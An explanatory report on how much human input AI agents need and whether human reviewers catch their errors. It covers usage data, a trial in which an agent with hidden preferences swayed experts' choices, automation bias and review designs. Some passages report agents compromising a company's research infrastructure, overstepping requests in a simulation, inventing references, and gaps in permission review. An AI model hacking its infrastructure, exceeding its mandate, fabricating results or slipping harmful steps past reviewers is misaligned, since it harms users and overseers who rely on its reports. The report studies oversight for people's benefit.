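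People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A compiler may need less oversight than the expected-loss rule seems to recommend for complex work, because it is fairly easy to test even though it is very hard to write. Lower involvement would be more worrying on complex tasks that nobody can test, but Anthropic did not publish a breakdown showing whether it occurs there.

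### Do better models need less input?

The best direct evidence that the need for input is falling comes from Anthropic staff using Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled. At OpenAI, agents' success rates also generally rose across several difficulty levels between January and July 2026.

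Better models probably explain much of this, but users and products changed too. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They lengthened smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users' growing trust and product improvements contributed. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds.

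People also give better models harder work. The estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% in about six months. By May 2026, 25.6% of the individual users sampled in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) had asked its coding agent, Codex, for at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

This shift can hide an improvement. Suppose that last year 80 of a team's 100 tasks were short and needed one intervention each, while the other 20 were long and needed four each, for an average of 1.6 per task. This year short tasks need an average of 0.5 interventions and long ones need three, but half the tasks are now long, so the overall average has risen to 1.75 even though both kinds of task need less help.

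Even when the task stays the same, greater skill removes only some of the human input. The reasons Claude Code stopped and the reasons people interrupted it give a rough idea of how much it could remove. The shares below are Anthropic's, and the last column is a judgement about what greater skill could do.

| Reason | Share | Could a more skilled model avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude stopped** | | |
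| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Often for technical choices, seldom for choices of aim |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Often, if it can reach the running system |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Only if it can infer or look up the answer |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | No, someone has to grant them |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | No, unless the user changes the rules |
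| **The person interrupted** | | |
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Corrections yes, context only if someone recorded it |
| Because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Mostly |
| To change the requirements | 5% | No |

The most common reason for interrupting combines the two things that matter most here, correcting a mistake and giving context. A correction makes up for the agent's lack of skill, while context supplies a fact it didn't have. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how the 32% divides between them.

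Experiments separate the effects of skill and context more clearly. In tests by Pu and colleagues and by Zhang and Coston, models that had the skill for a task often failed it when context was missing.

But more capable models do guess better, as Zhang and Coston's newer models did with the familiar employment data. They also make better use of the records they can access and may be more likely to notice when information is missing. These improvements help least when a patient is unusual or a minister's priorities differ from their predecessor's.

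Some human input is judgement that models could in principle acquire, rather than a missing fact or a preference. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to discover a new training technique by themselves, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best efforts reached 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. This early result covers only one paper, but it fits OpenAI's picture of agents that do a great deal of research work and make few of the choices. There is no obvious reason why this gap should last.

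Suppose an official spends two hours correcting the agent's mistakes in a report on the training programme and one hour explaining what the minister wants. If a better model cuts the corrections to 12 minutes, the total falls from three hours to one hour and 12 minutes, most of it spent on explanation. Even a model that made no mistakes would still need that hour of explanation. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking a larger share of people's effort.

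Total human work can also rise even as each task takes less of it. An official who used to spend three hours on one report may now spend 1.2 hours on each of four, or 4.8 hours in total. According to OpenAI's data, more of its researchers are running four or more agents at once, so each agent could get less attention even if the researchers work as hard as before.

A more capable agent may need less steering on each task but more oversight overall, because it can do more damage and the company has to do more to contain it. Skill also doesn't guarantee good conduct, which varies considerably between models. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, restored it with more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it placed further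 restrictions on its Astra model alone after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

### What memory and documents can supply

An agent can get some of its context from sources other than the person giving the instructions. Claude Code can load notes about a project at the start of a session, and other agents can search an organisation's files or keep a memory of earlier conversations. These features let people supply information once and use it many times.

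OpenAI's experience suggests that this can replace a lot of help from colleagues. Several of its teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical help channels also declined, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel run by people. It attributes the change to agents that are good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure, presumably by reading code, logs and error messages. This is a favourable case, because most of the evidence is on the computer and an agent can test whether a fix works.

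A patient's records would similarly give a chatbot details of long-term conditions and current medicines, which would have helped with some of the gaps in Bean and colleagues' conversations. But they would not include a symptom that began that morning. Records may also make an agent's answer look better informed than it is, as with the Indian investor whose profile had a gap that Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned.

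An agent that remembers a briefing can spread its cost over several reports. If a $300 explanation of the minister's aims serves ten reports instead of one, it costs $30 per report. But the aims may change after the agent stores them. If there is a 20% chance that a stored aim is out of date, and pursuing the wrong one would waste $5,000, relying on memory carries an expected loss of $1,000, so it is well worth $50 of someone's time to check. Confirming an old answer is usually quicker than explaining it again, so memory can save most of the effort even when the agent still has to ask.

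None of this helps when nobody has settled the aim. An agent that found an old speech in favour of higher wages could do harm by treating it as a decision. On a high-stakes task, the agent should therefore say which document or memory each important assumption came from, so the person can see which ones to confirm.

### What company data leave out

Usage data measure how much input people gave, which may differ from how much the task needed. A session could have no interruptions because the agent did well or because the user wasn't watching. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants gave the chatbots little information, and the results were poor. A company that counted only messages and interruptions might have recorded those conversations as efficient.

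The measures of success also favour tasks that are easy to check. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Anthropic's expertise study relied on signs such as passed tests, saved code and explicit user approval, and left out sessions with no clear goal. A recommendation about the training programme would produce few of these signs, and its real result might not be known for years. These figures therefore give the least coverage to the tasks that most need good human input.

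The data also come largely from software. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's autonomy study were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. People can test code by running it, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, and that trust may develop more slowly there. A lawyer who has used an agent for 750 sessions may therefore not be able to supervise it as loosely as a programmer with the same experience can.

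Companies see only part of the process as well. Anthropic cannot link the separate actions of other companies' agents into whole tasks, or see whether a person reviews the work afterwards. The expertise study leaves out sessions with no human participant. These make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and presumably involve the least human input. Claude classified the data in both studies. In the expertise study, Anthropic found the sessions too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

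Outside researchers can check some of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

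## Do human reviewers catch the errors that matter?

Companies can count how often people step in, but the count doesn't show what they missed. According to Anthropic, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Some users probably approve requests without reading them, but a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 requests would do damage, and two users each approve 930. One reads every request and refuses the 50 damaging ones, plus 20 harmless ones. The other refuses 70 at random, which stops three or four of the damaging ones. Their approval rates are identical, but the first user's catch rate is 100% and the second's is about 7%. To tell them apart, someone would have to know which requests were damaging.

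Interruptions are slightly better evidence of attention than approvals, because they at least show that somebody was watching. Anthropic argues that people can oversee AI effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

Open tasks are harder to study, because often nobody can say which of the agent's choices a reviewer should have rejected. A trial published in October 2026 avoided this problem by giving people agents with opposite preferences and comparing what the people decided.

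### An agent with a hidden preference

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment has caused. They wanted to test the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

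Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code on an analysis for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members an optional paid advisory service, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to all members or end it. About 40% of members had joined, and the board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The board had not defined productivity.

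Participants therefore had to make four analytical decisions before they could recommend anything. Both options were defensible each time.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare the change over time in farms that joined with the change in those that didn't | Compare the two groups' levels directly, with statistical adjustment |
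| Which farms to assess | Those that joined | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each farm produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

Each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Suppose nine small farms each gained 5% from the advice, while one large farm, which produces as much as the nine combined, gained nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if all farms are weighted equally and 2.5% if they are weighted by production. Both calculations are correct, but the board would make a different decision depending on which one it saw.

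In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined, for each participant, which option the agent would favour on each of the five decisions. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, to leave the data alone, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants knew none of this.

Participants chose the agent's favoured option in 86% of the analytical decisions. If the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

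The 86% and the 72 points are the same result in two forms. Let a be the share of people who choose an option when the agent favours it, and b the share who choose it when the agent favours the other one. A fair coin makes the two situations equally common, so

agreement with the agent = ½a + ½(1 − b) = 50% + (a − b)/2 = 50% + 36% = 86%.

If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions, or about three of the four in a typical analysis. In the other 28%, participants would have chosen the same option with either agent. Half of those choices matched the agent's preference by luck, so the 72-point figure is the better measure of the agent's influence.

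Even participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other side, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain direct effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A trial of 50 people can easily miss a real effect of that size, so this result is weak evidence either way. The agent's preference also seemed to make participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that was less certain still (p = 0.110).

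The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, by influencing the estimate behind it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% may be too high because there were so few recommendations to fit, but an indirect effect is to be expected when each choice can move the estimate past the board's threshold.

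### Did the experts know?

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as everyone else. Six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that the agent's position was chosen at random, according to Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*.

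Wright and other journalists concluded that the participants had been influenced without knowing it. The evidence that they didn't know is weaker than the evidence that they were influenced. People asked to justify a choice, including those persuaded by a colleague, normally give reasons without saying who suggested them. The participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

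Someone reading the justifications could not tell how much of the reasoning came from the agent, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on staff to report how they used AI. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) makes this point and adds that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

### Deference when no option is wrong

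Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance by counting how often they reject a right one. Both counts require knowing which recommendations are right. Neither yield per hectare nor yield per unit of cost is a wrong measure, so a participant who followed the agent every time would have made no countable mistake. These decisions also have no catch rate, which is one of the quantities needed to estimate the value of a review.

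Because the agents' preferences were assigned at random, researchers can measure deference without an answer key. The people who got one version of the agent should have had much the same skills and opinions as those who got the other, so a large difference in their choices must come from the agent. This shows how much a group deferred, but not whether a particular person deferred on a particular decision, since that person might have chosen the same option anyway.

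When both options are defensible, following the agent is probably fine for a single analysis with little at stake. An analyst who takes a competent colleague's advice on a close call saves time and makes no mistake.

It is less harmless when many analysts use the same agent. In runs without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options 91% of the time, so two such runs would match on all five decisions at least 83% of the time. Two human analysts would match about 3% of the time if analysts were evenly and independently divided on each decision. Real analysts are surely less divided than that, but the gap is large. Ten reports that used the same agent and reached the same conclusion might look like ten independent judgements but provide little more evidence than one.

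Some of these decisions also belong to someone else. Whether large farms should count for more depends partly on whom the cooperative exists to serve, which is for its board to decide. Similarly, it is for the minister to choose between higher wages and wider reach in the training programme. If the agent favours wages and the analyst goes along, they have made that choice for the minister without saying so in the report. Cornelißen points out that a review that looks only for mistakes won't catch this, because favouring wages isn't a mistake.

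### Fewer serious flaws

The agent also seems to have made the technical work much better. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese technology report. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

That comparison was not randomised. 新智元 reports that 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose to work without the agent. The percentages therefore amount to about 3 flawed analyses out of 50 with the agent and 6 out of 11 without it. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the 11 may have differed from the others in skill, effort or familiarity with such tools. At least part of the improvement is probably real, since an agent can run its own code and fix what breaks.

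So the agent improves one part of the work and influences another. A second analyst could find a coding error by reading the code, but no check would show that the first analyst had let the agent decide how to weight the farms. A company that compared only the number of flaws would see a clear improvement and have no reason to look for the agent's influence.

### How far the trial's results extend

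The trial's most important limit is that the researchers instructed the agent to take a side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. An agent without that instruction may have equally consistent preferences but argue for them less. The 91% figure shows that such an agent has preferences, but not how strongly it would argue for them.

The trial also used only one task with synthetic data, and no real farm depended on the answer. The participants knew the statistics but not the subject. Wright suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow the agent. That seems likely for the choice of productivity measure and weighting, but a farmer would have little basis for resisting the agent's choice of statistical method.

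Nearly a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in analysis. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent. But with 50 participants, the trial could have detected only large differences between groups, so it is too early to conclude that expertise gives no protection.

The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect but more for the borderline results. Every adviser in the trial was an AI, so it does not show whether an agent sways people more than a confident human colleague would.

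### Tasks with better and worse answers

Experts can handle poor advice better when they work in their own field and some answers are clearly better than others. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 US critical-care physicians on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians had to decide how much fluid, if any, to give a patient and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

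The AI in this study found the 100 past hospital cases most similar to a patient's and recommended whichever treatment had the lowest death rate among them. In 6,928 earlier patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than what doctors had done. Its advantage shrank significantly or disappeared in some kinds of complex case, and those were the cases where doctors had told the researchers they most wanted help.

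The experiment used six such cases. A panel of five specialists, who had not seen the AI's output, rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal. Each case had one to four optimal treatments, so the task was still partly open-ended. Each physician got one of three kinds of advice, except on one randomly chosen case, where they got none.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Result if they had always followed the advice |
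|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the AI alone. Their net improvement was equivalent to correcting 36% of its poor recommendations ((56.3 − 31.8) ÷ (100 − 31.8) = 0.36). Some of that improvement reflects their own knowledge of sepsis rather than good reviewing, since physicians who saw no advice would score 22% on the same calculation. No kind of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice.

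The physicians also relied on the AI more than they should have. They chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they saw no advice, and the increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations. But when the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment more often, typically keeping the recommended fluids and changing the vasopressors. Neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further from the recommendation. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

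Sivaraman and colleagues found that offering physicians several options helped no more than giving them no advice, and that conflicting options frustrated some physicians. They had expected less prescriptive advice to leave physicians freer to reason for themselves.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that physicians resist AI better than data analysts do. The farming agent wrote the code and argued for its choices in conversation, while the sepsis system only displayed a treatment. The physicians also could not hand over the work, because they had to read the case themselves before choosing.

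An AI's argument or explanation may make reviewers defer to it more without improving their decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation. Evaluators followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone, so the extra agreement must have included wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Evaluators with either kind of AI help still screened better than those working alone.

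### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The sepsis physicians showed signs of it when they moved towards good and poor recommendations about equally. The farming trial differs because nothing in the data contradicted the agent's choices.

The same trust can make people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without cancer-detection software. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software, possibly because they looked less closely where it had marked nothing. But six is a very small group, and if the researchers picked them by their unaided scores, some decline would be likely by chance.

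Attention also fades when errors are rare. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Companies automated a process because the machine controlled it better than the operator did, then asked the operator to watch the machine for faults. Experiments on vigilance had already shown that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

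Reviewers can become less vigilant as a system improves, because they see fewer errors. If one draft in ten is faulty, someone who reviews 20 drafts a day will see two faulty ones daily. If one in a thousand is faulty, they will see one every ten weeks. In Lijo's model of checking, reviewers sensibly check less as a system improves. Loss of vigilance is a separate problem, since it affects reviewers who intend to read every line. A catch rate measured when errors were common may therefore be far too high once errors are rare.

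Anchoring is the influence of a first number or proposal on later judgements, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Cornelißen thinks the farming agent anchored participants, since it usually stated its preference before they had one. Anchoring affects experienced people too. In a study that The Transmitter describes, researchers manipulated the listing prices of homes and found that estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience were swayed as much as undergraduates. The professionals mostly denied being influenced, although the students admitted it. That denial is better evidence of unnoticed influence than anything in the farming trial.

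A finished draft is a particularly strong anchor because it gives the reviewer a number, a method and an argument at once. This can be useful when the draft is close to the right answer, as with the physicians who changed one part of a recommended treatment, but it is less useful when the draft's basic approach is wrong. A reviewer who receives a polished report on how the training programme affected wages will probably make small corrections to the wage estimate, and may never ask whether wages were the right thing to measure.

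Bainbridge also argued that people keep a skill by using it, and that automation gives them less practice. Automation takes over the easier parts of a job and leaves people the harder ones. They have to step in when something unusual has happened, which is when they need the most skill. The first operators of an automated plant had learned by running the process by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. She saw an irony in this, since the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the largest investment in training.

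The parallel with reviewing AI work is fairly close. An analyst who has not chosen a comparison group without help in several years will be slower to see what is wrong with an agent's choice. A trial of about an hour can't test this, so researchers would have to follow the same analysts for much longer. One important difference is that an operator in an emergency may have only seconds, while someone reviewing a report can usually stop and look things up. Lost practice might therefore make reviews slower and more expensive before it makes them worse.

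Whether reviewers catch the errors that matter depends on their realising that they need to look something up, and AI advice may make them less likely to realise it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. People with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

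These experiments show that people who would have admitted they didn't know will often accept a wrong answer from an AI. The AI's advice was always wrong, so we can't conclude from them whether AI helps or harms people on average. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made participants follow the AI less and decline to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. A reviewer who is penalised for mistakes may therefore be more careful, but probably not as careful as someone who never saw the AI's answer.

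## How should human review be arranged so that it works?

An organisation can decide when its reviewers look at the work, what they see and how many of them look, even though it can't make them immune to fatigue or persuasion. Most arrangements are versions or combinations of these five.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | An interruption at each step | People stop reading the requests |
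| Approve at chosen decision points | Full attention a few times, plus the work of choosing the points | Harm can happen between them |
| Monitor, with power to interrupt | Continuous attention | The agent may act faster than anyone can follow |
| Check a sample afterwards | Time in proportion to the sample | The harm has already happened |
| Add a second independent reader | Another full review | Both readers may miss the same thing |

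### Approving every action

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

Some participants approved or refused each action. For others, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the user. The rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

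| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Oversteps blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules did worst because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps the agent asked about. People who were asked to approve each action let through 40% of oversteps. Yan added some participants to the rules group later without randomising them, which weakens the comparison.

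Approving everything came out ahead in this test, but the test involved little more than two minutes of decisions, and the approach looks worse over longer use. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review was part of the problem in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, without which they could face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show users what they were approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

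Even a careful reader can be unable to judge an action, because the information needed may not be in that action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. If an agent copies the names of people on the training programme into a spreadsheet, and an hour later attaches the spreadsheet to an email to a contractor, each request looks fine by itself.

According to the modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), more review requests can make the outcome less safe, because each one uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and eight of those ten are among the 50 that look riskiest. A reviewer who sees only those 50 and catches 90% of the harmful ones stops 7.2 a day on average. If the same reviewer checks all 500 and the catch rate drops to 40%, the average is 4. The paper's results come from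 models of fatigue rather than measurements of people, so the best number of requests for a real reviewer is unknown.

### Approval at chosen decisions

Several companies already require human approval for only some actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers of safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for approval before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft argues that a person should review only high-impact or uncertain actions.

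The fullest test of human approval at chosen points comes from social science. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a research workflow called HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research). AI agents propose a question, criticise the method and write the paper, while fixed, reproducible code prepares the data and runs the statistics. A person must approve the work at three gates: the research question, the identification strategy (the plan for telling cause from coincidence), and the decision to publish.

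The unconstrained version used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same instructions for the agents that both versions shared. But the AI wrote its own code for the data and statistics, and no human reviewed its work at any gate. Each version produced 100 studies, 25 from each of four datasets. Three experts judged every result.

| | HLER | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
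| The causal argument was credible | 65% | 31% |
| The text matched the results | 78% | 29% |
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |

The fall from 72% to 16% is large, but it partly reflects how the researchers counted failures. They recorded a success if the person at the gate refused to publish a flawed study, because the workflow had contained the failure. That explains how 35 of HLER's 100 studies could lack a credible causal argument while only 16 counted as failures. Stopping a bad study is valuable, but it leaves a ministry without the answer it needs about its training programme. At most 65 of HLER's runs ended in a sound study, compared with 28 of the unconstrained ones.

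The counting also weakens the blinding. The experts weren't told which workflow had produced a study, but a record that ended with a human refusal could only have come from HLER.

Of the 16 remaining failures, five were mainly weak causal arguments and four were questions the data couldn't answer. Three involved invented references or facts, three misdescribed their own results, and one was a processing error. Without constraints, invented material had been the largest category, at 21 runs. The gates and fixed code were therefore best at removing faults that someone can check against a source. The causal argument, the most open part of the work, remained the hardest.

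A further 80 runs on two of the datasets separated the human gates from the fixed code.

| Critical failures | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the gap between 20% and 35% is only three runs. Both features seem to help, and fixed code alone did at least as well as people alone. It's not obvious why, since data processing was the main fault in only one failed run of each workflow in the larger experiment. Perhaps bad code showed up as other faults, such as text that didn't match the results.

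### Why the gates helped most on unfamiliar data

The four datasets differed in how often researchers had written about them. Zhu and colleagues used mentions in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as a rough measure of how familiar each would be to the model.

| Dataset | PubMed mentions | Failures, HLER | Failures, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 12% | 64% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 16% | 72% |
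| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 20% | 64% |
| Population registers from Liaoning, about 1749–1909 | 2 | 16% | 88% |

HLER failed at about the same rate everywhere, so the gain was largest where the unsupervised AI did worst. Zhu and colleagues explain this with a model that treats each AI answer as a random draw. In the model, unfamiliar material lowers the quality of all the draws, so more answers fall below an acceptable standard and the human has more to rescue.

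The same model gives the best way to divide a researcher's attention between gates and general oversight of the project:

share for gates = (1 ÷ a) × ln(k × n × a ÷ g).

Here a is the benefit of a unit of attention at a gate, g is its benefit in general oversight, n is the number of candidate answers the AI produces, and k measures how closely those answers cluster in quality. Gates are worth having only if k × n × a is greater than g. The model predicts that gates will achieve more on unfamiliar data, but the share of attention people should spend on them doesn't increase, because familiarity isn't in the formula.

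The evidence for the prediction is weak. The old Liaoning registers produced 22 failures in 25 unconstrained runs, against 16 for two of the other datasets, a difference that could be chance. The smallest gain also came from the dataset with the second-fewest mentions rather than the most famous one. Still, it makes sense for people to check the AI's work more carefully where it has less information, and a ministry's own records are probably more like the Liaoning registers than UK Biobank.

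The researchers did not measure how long people spent at the gates or whether different people would have decided differently. A run cost about a dollar in computing, but without knowing how much human time was spent, nobody can work out what it cost to prevent each failure.

### Letting risk decide how many people look

Medicine has better evidence on where to direct limited human attention. In European breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or a process in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

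| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's latest results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Giving every woman one reader instead of two would have cut it by about half, so only a small share of examinations can have needed a second reader.

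Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include the ones the readers missed. The trial showed that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

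In MASAI, the AI removed the second reader from most cases, but a person still read every mammogram. The remaining reader matters because the AI's score is a much better guide to some cancers than to others. In a Norwegian cohort, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of those that appeared later. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second unchanged. A hospital that let low-scoring mammograms go unread would lose its main protection against missing the cancers that the AI scores too low.

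Other trials keep two radiologists and add the AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one in which the radiologists didn't see the AI's result, and any examination the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This found more cancers than the usual arrangement but saved no reading time. The extra reader is useful because it judges independently. Two readers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are unrelated, but only 60% if they miss the same ones.

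In November 2026, England began a larger trial of AI in breast screening that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Mammography suits this approach unusually well because most missed cancers are eventually discovered, so developers can check whether the risk scores are reliable. A ministry that asked an AI to score its policy reports for risk would have no such record to check the scores against.

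### A doctor who reviews later

Diagnosing a patient from a conversation is more open-ended than reading a mammogram. Google's g-AMIE questions a patient by text but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or personal advice. It then writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later reads the write-up alongside the full transcript, edits the write-up, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

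Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases played by actors. A group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took the same cases under the same restrictions as the AI, g-AMIE. The supervising doctors didn't know who had prepared each file. Independent doctors rated the overall quality of the reviewed case favourably for 68% of g-AMIE's files, 43% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 35% of the early-career doctors'.

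Review took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The comparison wasn't randomised, and text consultations are slow for doctors who are used to talking.

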